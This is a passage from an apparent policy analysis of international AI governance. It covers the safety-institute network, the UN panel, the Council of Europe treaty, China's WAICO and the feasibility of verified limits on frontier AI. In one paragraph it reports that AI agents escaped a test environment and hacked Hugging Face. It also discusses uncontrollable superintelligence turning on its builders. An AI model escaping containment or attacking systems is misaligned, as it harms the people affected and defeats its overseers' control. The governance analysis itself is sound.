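An analyst argues in a circle if she infers from a body's informality that its members had little reason to cheat, then cites that body as evidence that informal bodies suit problems where nobody is tempted to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues warn researchers against inferring what governments wanted from the outcome they are trying to explain. Such reasoning would suggest that supervisors on the Basel Committee had no reason to favour their own countries' banks.

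Old institutions are an especially poor guide to what states would choose now. Koremenos and colleagues note that institutions change slowly and often differ from what governments would create if they started again. A voting rule from the 1940s, for example, is weak evidence of what today's members would accept.

Studying only the institutions that exist also misses the proposals that governments rejected. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The plan appears in none of the three data sets because it produced neither a treaty nor an organisation. Someone who studied only the IAEA would learn that states can accept inspectors, but not that the two most powerful states had failed to agree on much stronger controls a decade earlier.

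A fairer test would describe the obstacle using evidence from before governments chose a form, such as negotiators' memos, trade figures and estimates of how quickly others could detect a breach. The researcher would then write down a prediction and compare it with the outcome. Ideally, the person describing the obstacle would not know the outcome. For FATF, the evidence would include the bank secrecy laws and financial flows of the 1980s, which would probably have led the researcher to predict a treaty. The researcher should count that as a failed prediction, instead of deciding afterwards that money laundering had never needed much enforcement.

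## The forms governments have chosen for AI since 2023

Most of the AI bodies that governments have set up since 2023 are too new to judge by their results. Their tasks are clear enough, though, to compare the form governments chose for each body with the form that would suit its tasks under the criteria from earlier sections.

| Task | Main obstacle | What the criteria predict | What governments chose |
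|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on how to test AI models | Coordination on methods | An informal network of specialist agencies | An informal network of specialist agencies |
| Assess what AI can do and what harm it may cause | Uncertainty about the state of the world | A central panel that no single government controls | A UN panel of independent experts |
| Protect people's rights from harmful uses of AI | Each government's temptation to break the rules at home | Binding rules that domestic courts and regulators apply | A treaty that relies on national oversight |
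| Help poorer countries use AI | Disagreement over who pays and who benefits | Wide membership, pooled money and a small staff, with or without a treaty | A treaty-based organisation |
| Keep rivals from misreading each other | Uncertainty about preferences and behaviour | Regular private talks | Talks between the United States and China |
| Limit the most dangerous AI development | A strong temptation to cheat in secret | Binding rights of access and independent inspectors | No international body |

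The matches in the first five rows are weak evidence for the criteria, because anyone filling in the third column today already knows the fourth. The last row is more informative because governments have built no institution there, although under the criteria it should have the strongest one.

### Testing models together

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. The network has no founding treaty, and each institute answers to its own government, so it is a transgovernmental network like the Basel Committee.

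The main output of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been joint testing. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered models working in several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, they can find out whether their methods caused the difference. Agreeing on methods is close to a pure coordination problem, since an institute gains little from using methods that nobody else can reproduce.

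The network also shows how easily an informal body can change. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" from the name may have helped keep the United States involved, and members could do it without amending a treaty.

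But the network has no authority over AI companies. The institutes mostly test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so their access depends on what each developer agrees to share. China is also outside the network. Joint testing therefore helps friendly governments compare results, but they can't use it to find out what a rival is building.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

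The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 with a single resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss AI policy. Both deal only with non-military AI and rely on UN staff.

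A General Assembly resolution can create a UN body without any state having to ratify it. This mattered because the United States opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's first 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If a treaty had been needed to create the panel, the United States could have stayed out, and other governments might have waited to see whether it would change its mind.

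The panel published its first findings in July 2026, when the Dialogue met for the first time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the panel to weighing the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and describes AI's potential benefits as enormous, including for health and development. The next Dialogue takes place in May 2027.

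Rational design theory predicts this kind of centralisation when states don't know the consequences of their actions (conjecture C2). The theory that governments start with existing institutions fits too, because the UN already had a membership, staff and voting rules. The panel suits questions that published research can answer. But its experts have no right to see a company's unpublished test results or a government's secret projects, so it can do much less to reduce uncertainty about behaviour.

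The Dialogue has even less power, since its participants can't adopt binding rules. On Vabulas and Snidal's spectrum it is closest to a conference series, though it takes place inside a formal organisation.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that countries outside Europe can also join. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Georgia and the EU.

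A government that uses AI to spy on its critics mainly harms its own citizens. Other governments lose little and have little reason to retaliate, so national courts and regulators have to do most of the enforcement. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) follows this logic. Each party must set up or designate at least one national body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference, supported by the Council's existing staff, can make recommendations about how to interpret and apply the treaty, but it can't inspect laboratories or fine governments.

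The obligations are also looser than one might expect of a treaty. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. Public authorities must follow its principles, but each party can choose whether to apply those principles directly to private companies or address the risks from companies in some other way. This resembles the trade-off Guzman describes, in which states get a binding text by asking less of one another.

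Signing the convention doesn't yet commit a state to these duties. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and enters into force about three months later. The EU's equivalent of ratifying is to "conclude" the treaty. The European Commission proposed this in June 2025, and its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied the proposal.

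The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves enforcement to national authorities because of the nature of the problem, but the Council probably chose a treaty because conventions are what it usually produces. This one is number 225 in its treaty series. Even if compliance is high, it may be hard to credit the treaty, because governments that already regulate AI will find it easiest to ratify. Von Stein found the same screening effect with the IMF's rules on payments.

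### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but that meeting did not lead to a regular series.

A dialogue is a reasonable response when governments are uncertain about each other's preferences. If one government thinks the other is racing to build a dangerous system, the other can explain in private talks what it is doing and what it fears. Neither has to accept inspectors or win a vote in its legislature first. This is an advantage for the United States, because treaties are hard to get through the Senate.

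Talks do much less to reduce uncertainty about what the other government is doing. A government that was secretly breaking a limit on AI development would have an incentive to claim it was complying, so its rival would need another way to check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in arms control. The dialogue might still help if officials used it to work out what each side could observe and which limits would be worth negotiating.

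Power also helps explain why the two governments talk to each other separately. A limit on the most advanced AI would have little effect if either ignored it, so each can do more to block an agreement than almost any other state. In larger bodies, each would also have to answer to governments with less at stake in the technology.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has chosen a much more formal body, although the task seems to need less formality. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026.

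Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38.

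The founders are unlikely to be bound by the agreement yet. A state that has signed a treaty but still has to ratify it must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's other terms. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *Decision on Approving the Agreement on Establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first signatory to ratify it (Yicai, *Foreign Ministry: China Takes the Lead in Approving the Agreement*, 2026). He also said China would keep working to get WAICO running, so the organisation was not yet fully operating.

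The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry's summary mentions no limits on what members may develop, no inspections and no penalties. It also omits WAICO's organs, voting rules, budget and conditions for entry into force. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance after the first 37 countries had signed.

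The clearest account of what WAICO will do comes from the RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of which were among WAICO's original signatories. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China also wants to help developing countries build their own expertise. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 training places for these countries alongside WAICO's launch.

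WAICO's voting rules and funding will matter a great deal once they are settled, because listing equal treatment as a principle doesn't guarantee equal influence. China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 and holds about 26 percent of its votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone. If WAICO gives each member one vote but depends on China for most of its money, China could still have considerable informal influence of the kind Stone found at the IMF.

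### Is WAICO a rival institution?

WAICO does not seem designed to solve an enforcement problem. Enforcement would require the states whose cheating matters most, rules that those states might want to break, and some way of catching them. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and its known functions give members little to cheat on. A country that ignores a shared technical standard mostly makes its own systems less compatible with everyone else's, and a country that accepts training places makes no promise that it could secretly break.

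Competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied governments set up a new body to challenge an existing one, fits better. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping said at the launch that WAICO answered a call from the Global South (developing countries). China was not a member of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which was launched in 2020 mostly by advanced economies. It therefore could not shape their rules from inside or threaten to leave.

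WAICO still only loosely fits the process Morse and Keohane describe, in which a coalition turns to a new institution after trying and failing to change an old one from within. China and most of WAICO's other founders were never inside the Western-led bodies. The UN includes them all, but China proposed WAICO a month before the General Assembly settled the terms of its own panel, so China can't have been reacting to the panel's failure. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended WAICO's launch and called it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. His remark was friendly but didn't address how the UN and WAICO should divide the work.

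Technical standards would be better evidence of rivalry. If WAICO adopts standards that conflict with those of existing international bodies, and its members follow WAICO's, it will be competing for authority. If it mainly helps members use existing standards, it will look more like a development agency.

Rational design theory explains WAICO better if the obstacle to cooperation is disagreement over how to divide the gains. The theory predicts that membership widens as this disagreement grows (conjecture M3), and WAICO says it is open to more countries. But most of the rich countries that could pay for computers and training have not joined. Unless they do, the members can share only what China and a few others provide.

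None of this explains why WAICO needed a treaty. Governments could have shared training and technical standards through an informal group with a small office, which is roughly how GPAI began. At least four other explanations are plausible.

Ratification was easy for China. Its legislature approved the agreement 113 days after the signing, and nobody expected a close vote. A government that can ratify so easily gives up little by choosing a treaty. This fits Roger's point about domestic constraints, though he tested it only on rich democracies.

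China may also have chosen a form it already knew. In May 2025, two months before Li proposed WAICO, 33 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to found the International Organization for Mediation, another treaty-based body that China had promoted. Mediation and AI present very different problems, so the similar form suggests that China did not choose it mainly to suit the problem.

Many of the other founders may have wanted a formal organisation for the practical help it can bring, as Vabulas and Snidal suggest of African governments. The training places fit that explanation. A permanent headquarters in Shanghai also gives China a standing that it would lose if the chair rotated every year, as it does in the G20.

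The agreement's rules on funding and voting should help to distinguish between these explanations. Large guaranteed contributions from China would suggest that the founders wanted reliable help. A Chinese veto with a small budget would point more towards status and control as motives.

### How Guey and colleagues scored fifteen instruments

The most systematic attempt to place WAICO among other AI bodies is *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tsinghua University. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they had to score WAICO from China's public statements about what it would be.

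The study covers fifteen prominent AI instruments and institutions from Western-led groups, the UN system, regional organisations in the Global South and China's own initiatives. It scores each one's breadth of membership from 0 (a small club) to 1 (open to every state), and its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries from 0 to 2. The formality score, from 0 to 5, gives one point each for a published charter, staff, a budget, voting rules and a settled membership.

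They also measured each instrument's emphasis on various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. A negative score means more emphasis on rights and safety than on sovereignty, development and openness, and a positive score means the reverse.

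| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
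| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide on AI | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| GPAI | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | States with certain capabilities | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
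| G7 Hiroshima process | States that share certain values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share certain values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, since no established multilateral body is open to all states whatever their political values and also focuses on development. In their scoring, only China's own 2023 initiative comes close, and it is a declaration without an organisation.

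The position may be less empty than Guey and colleagues suggest. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and gets the top score for development. Its orientation score of +1.0 is half a point below that of China's initiative. If another researcher had scored the recommendation half a point higher on sovereignty, the two would have identical scores for orientation, breadth and development. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable readers could score individual cases differently, and they have not yet measured how often independent coders would agree.

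The index can also give different texts the same score. A text that gives full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, scores 3 − 1, or +2.0, which is WAICO's score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an organisation ignores safety. A text that mentions none of the five principles scores 0, as does one that balances them.

The formality scores need even more careful interpretation because they put laws, declarations and organisations on one scale. The EU AI Act scores highest although it is a regulation, not an organisation. Guey and colleagues explain that a binding law's score reflects the institutions that apply it. The OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's convention both score 4, but only the convention is a treaty. If WAICO acquires staff, a budget and voting rules, it could eventually score 5 without gaining any power over its members.

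Guey and colleagues' interpretation is more useful than most commentary on a new organisation because they say what later evidence could prove it wrong. They expect WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the list of signatories confirms this. They also expect its founding arrangements to set no political conditions for joining. The official summary mentions none, though the detailed rules for admitting members would be better evidence.

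Their third prediction is that few members will also belong to GPAI. It holds so far, since three of the first 37 signatories (Brazil, Serbia and Senegal) belong to both. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, on the car and technology website Supercar Blondie, lists Senegal among the original signatories. The article's regional totals match Reuters'.

But WAICO's membership overlaps with that of other bodies, so it looks less like one side of a divided world. Kenya, which is on the same list, helped launch the network of AI safety institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention two years before it signed WAICO's agreement. Such governments may want training and investment from China without giving up their links to Western-led bodies. Guey and colleagues first treat WAICO as competitive regime creation, but conclude that it is best understood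 as a way for developing countries to coordinate their positions and take them to larger forums. The membership so far supports that conclusion.

### What governments have left informal

The summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 have produced political declarations, and the G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Governments have left joint testing of models to their AI safety institutes and left discussion between the United States and China to officials. They have discussed the risks of advanced AI most directly through these channels, but none of them creates a legal duty to limit the technology.

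Informality suits some of this work because testing methods change quickly and officials can discuss a suspected danger more frankly in private. But an informal agreement is a poor way to set a limit that would be profitable to break. If a government agreed at a summit to stop its companies from training a certain kind of model, no international staff would have the right to check whether it had done so.

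The more formal bodies wouldn't fill this gap either. The UN panel assesses evidence, the Council of Europe's treaty relies on national oversight, and WAICO's announced work mostly concerns access and standards. What governments find acceptable explains this pattern better than the temptation to cheat does, since they have accepted formal legal arrangements mainly where they give up little control over advanced AI. That doesn't prove they would reject stronger controls, because a government might refuse to limit itself alone but accept limits that also bound its rivals.

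The EU is the clearest exception to the lack of enforcement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, evaluate those models itself, and fine the companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can't use these powers to inspect another government's programme, and the law excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

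The UN Security Council could in principle compel states as well. If it decided that an AI programme threatened international peace, it could order a government to stop or to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so either could block an order against itself.

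## Judging proposals for an international AI safety body

No existing international body could verify compliance with a limit on advanced AI, but researchers have been designing one since at least 2018. That year, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would start informally and bring together officials, companies and academics to discuss policy and set standards. In their 2020 update, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, they acknowledged that a new body was not the only option because the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun similar work. Governments have since cooperated informally, but through several groups instead of one.

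Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether one body should oversee AI. A single body would avoid duplicated work and have more influence over states. It would also take longer to set up, adapt poorly to new technology and give lobbyists a single target. If it failed publicly, governments might lose faith in better designs. Cihon and his co-authors expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and it has. Their main example of a powerful central body was the WTO, although the United States had disabled its appeals system two months before their paper appeared.

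*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible institutions. Duncan Snidal, who helped write the rational design conjectures, is a co-author.

| Proposed institution | Main tasks | Closest equivalent by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's scientific panel |
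| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Safety institutes compare testing methods, but nobody monitors compliance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and spread access to it | WAICO, which offers training but has announced no frontier models |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and access to models | Joint tests by safety institutes, without a shared laboratory |

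*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, covering scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits. It leaves open whether a new organisation should begin as a formal body or an informal club. It also warns that many proposals copy decades-old organisations and take too little account of what has changed since, including a US shift from treaties to non-binding agreements. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies for most of the seven models, but not for enforcement.

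*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any AI developed with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, whereas the existing network still has no authority over companies.

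Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025, MIRI went further by publishing an example of an agreement, outlined in its *Summary*, to prevent anyone from building one. In July 2026, a post on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog argued that WAICO should be able to monitor compliance with safety standards, but the official summary of WAICO's agreement mentions no such power.

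*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the website Just Security in November 2026, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that governments can constrain frontier AI (the most advanced models) in ways that others can verify, report and audit. The argument for restraint depends on this second claim, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma each state still gains by cheating if nobody is checking.

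### Matching five tasks to forms

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, discusses whether governments should use international law to govern AI. Under the criteria from earlier sections, the answer differs from task to task.

| Task | Main obstacle | Form that suits it | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Nobody knows what advanced AI will do | An independent panel of experts | No |
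| Evaluation standards | Countries test models in different ways | A network of specialist agencies with a small shared office | Not unless the results decide which models companies may sell |
| Incident reporting | A report embarrasses whoever makes it | A closed group with a confidential shared office | Not at first |
| Emergency response | Officials have to coordinate within hours | Named contacts and rehearsed procedures | Not unless someone can order a shutdown abroad |
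| Verified limits on frontier development | Secret cheating pays | A treaty with independent inspectors | Yes |

An expert panel doesn't need a treaty because nobody has to obey its findings. Its problem is access to evidence. Maas and Villalobos cite researchers who point out that climate scientists have rich public data, while technology companies restrict access to theirs. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies on their territory to share test results with the panel. Experts also can't settle every disagreement about risk. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developed and developing countries disagree sharply about what makes AI dangerous.

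Setting evaluation standards is a coordination problem as long as the results are used only as information. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, nine governments and nine companies agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. But if a test determines whether a company can sell its model, each government has a reason to favour tests its own companies will pass. The network would then face the kind of dispute that Verdier thinks networks handle badly.

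Cheating on incident reporting is easier to prevent than it looks. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Other developers can learn from such reports, but the company involved and its government may prefer not to disclose an incident.

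Suppose ten governments each have one incident a year. A report is worth 1 to each of the other nine, and the government that reports loses 3 through embarrassment. If everyone reports, each government gains 9 − 3, or 6, a year. A government that hides its incidents gains 9 a year until the others find out and cut it off, after which it gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, the formula for the detection lag shows that governments still do better by reporting honestly even if discovery takes four years. If a confidential office reduces the loss from reporting from 3 to 1, this holds even if discovery takes nine years.

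The group therefore does not need inspectors. It can also stay small, because members can withhold reports from outsiders, as conjecture M1 requires for restricted membership to work. The main risk is that an excluded country has a serious accident that a shared report would have prevented, so members would probably want to send urgent warnings to everyone.

Governments have no time to negotiate during an emergency, so preparation matters most. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter from the UN Foundation, describes how the failure of American air traffic data in late 2026 led to a nationwide ground stop. More than 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely over four hours, and international flights followed standing protocols. The newsletter recommends aviation as a model for AI. The model suits standards, accident reports and emergency procedures, because airlines and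 governments rarely gain from an unsafe flight, but it works poorly for limits that a government could gain by breaking.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the channel and the accompanying dialogue as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less likely to misread one another. Neither includes verification. That is acceptable for an emergency channel, because a government that wants help has a reason to tell the truth.

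### Could a body verify limits on frontier AI?

Suppose governments considered a rule requiring auditors' approval before anyone trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The five questions from the first section help identify what kind of body could make this rule work.

Before considering whether cheating blocks cooperation, an analyst has to rule out Deadlock, in which at least one essential government prefers a race to any agreement. War on the Rocks quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he means it, and believes the United States will win, no institution will help. If Martin and Kelly are right that restraint is rational for both countries, preferring a race is a mistake, but the two governments would have to agree. The rest of this analysis assumes that they do.

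A limit on the computation used to train AI models would be very hard to enforce, because a more advanced model could bring military and commercial advantages and a government could train one in secret. States would also have to agree on the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations that computers perform in training a model), a 10,000-fold difference. A strict limit would tend to preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it took effect, so the country behind would want something in return.

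The earlier formula shows how much inspection the enforcement problem requires. I use the same invented figures as before: mutual cooperation is worth 3 per period, mutual defection is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Threshold, (T − 3)/(T − 1) | Longest detection lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| 5.5 | 0.56 | 2 periods |
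| 7 | 0.67 | 1 period |
| 12 | 0.82 | None |

Raising the temptation from 5 to 5.5 cuts the tolerable lag from three periods to two, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8² is 0.64. If each period is six months, inspectors and governments have a year instead of 18 months to discover and respond to a breach. An inspectorate that is fast enough when governments sign the treaty may therefore be too slow a few years later, once AI is more valuable.

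An international AI safety body would need inspectors who could find a large training run quickly. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so inspectors could count chips and check how data centres use them. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as easy to detect and measure, partly because few companies supply the hardware.

An international AI safety body could not rely on testing finished models. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model can also do badly on a test because the tester asked the question in the wrong way. A limit on computing power is easier to check, although computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

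The limit would also have to change. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. Some researchers propose reviewing the limit once a year, and others every couple of months. A treaty amendment that every member has to ratify would be too slow, so the body would need the power to adjust the limit by vote.

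The treaty should not have an escape clause like those in trade agreements, because a government could keep any model it trained while the limit was suspended.

Governments would also need to agree on their responses in advance. If the tolerable lag is two periods and governments take one to decide what to do, inspectors have only one to find a breach. Every state that can train frontier models or that supplies the chips would have to take part, even unfriendly ones, because a dangerous system built outside the group could still harm its members.

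Law and delegated authority could give inspectors a right of access that a government can't withdraw without breaching a treaty. A treaty could also help governments control their own companies. Private companies build most of the leading American models, so a president's promise of access would have little effect unless American law required those companies to admit inspectors.

Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's word that a suspicious data centre was harmless, so inspectors would have to be independent. But they might learn military or commercial secrets, and their conclusions could be inconvenient for any government.

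How much authority to delegate is a separate choice. Scholefield and colleagues would let the network of institutes pause development, so foreign officials could halt an American or Chinese project. A narrower version would let inspectors declare a breach and require the government concerned to stop the work within a fixed time. This delegates less authority and would be easier to accept, but it would slow the response and leave the final step to the government under suspicion.

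An informal arrangement could start within months and wouldn't need a vote in the US Senate, but the two governments would give up any right to look inside each other's data centres. They could still watch from outside, as they did with atmospheric nuclear tests. Satellites can probably find a very large data centre, but a satellite image can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

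An informal limit would therefore do little to deter cheating. Informal talks could still help governments agree on what counts as a training run, or try out inspection methods at a few sites that each side volunteers.

The United States and China could each block the treaty. If all 100 US senators voted, 67 would have to support it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats after the November 2026 elections, so even a united party would need 11 Republicans. He thinks some Republicans are sympathetic, but describes Trump as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation. That opposition matters because Congress can't ratify a treaty without the president, though it can override his veto of an ordinary law.

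China could approve a treaty more easily, but its leaders might not accept foreign inspectors or a limit that kept China behind. So far, the strongest arrangement both governments have accepted is a dialogue and an incident channel, which is much less than a verified limit requires.

### When cheating brings a permanent lead

Retaliation would no longer deter cheating if a secret project gave one country a lasting military or economic advantage.

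Suppose a successful project brings the cheating state a payoff of W in every later period, whatever the others do. If inspectors discover the project before it succeeds, the others stop it and the state gets only P from then on. Let *q* be the chance of discovery in time, and assume that the preparation is short enough to ignore. Cheating then brings an average of (1 − *q*)W + *q*P per period, compared with R for keeping the agreement. The state has no reason to cheat if

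*q* ≥ (W − R)/(W − P).

The fraction has the same form as before but without the discount factor, because the state is choosing between lasting streams of benefits. Patient governments are therefore no easier to deter than impatient ones. With R = 3 and P = 1, the required chance of discovery rises quickly.

| Payoff from a permanent lead (W) | Chance of timely discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
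| 6 | 60% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 21 | 90% |

Several imperfect methods might together be good enough. If inspectors track chip sales, monitor electricity use and interview employees, and each method has an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one exposes it is 78 percent. That is enough for a prize of 6 but not 11. The true chance would probably be lower, because a government that can hide a project from one method is likely to have prepared for the others.

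Negotiators could also set the limit far below the level of AI they fear. A cheating state would then have to break the rule for longer before gaining a decisive lead, so inspectors would have more chances to catch it. But a stricter limit would also restrict more AI that is useful and harmless.

Some supporters of a treaty argue that a permanent lead in AI would not be worth having. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents. The speaker warns that a superintelligent AI that humans can't control might kill its builders along with everyone else.

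If governments believe this argument, a lower chance of discovery is enough to deter them from cheating. Suppose W is 6, but a government thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its own system will escape control and leave it with nothing. The average prize falls to 4.5, and the required chance of discovery falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. If the government thinks the chance of disaster is 50 percent, it has no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

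But the government most likely to cheat is the one most confident in its engineers, and better safety techniques would make more governments confident. Treaty drafters don't seem to rely on fear alone. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, ties the treaty's stability to the ability to verify every party's compliance. A scientific panel could still make verification less demanding by persuading governments that the danger is real.

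### The September call

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on frontier AI, led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

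These three functions need different kinds of institution. A network of specialist agencies could set technical standards, and an informal group could call an urgent meeting. Verifying limits would require rights of access that only a treaty is likely to provide. If governments put all three functions into one institution, the standards and the meetings may have to wait until they agree on inspectors.

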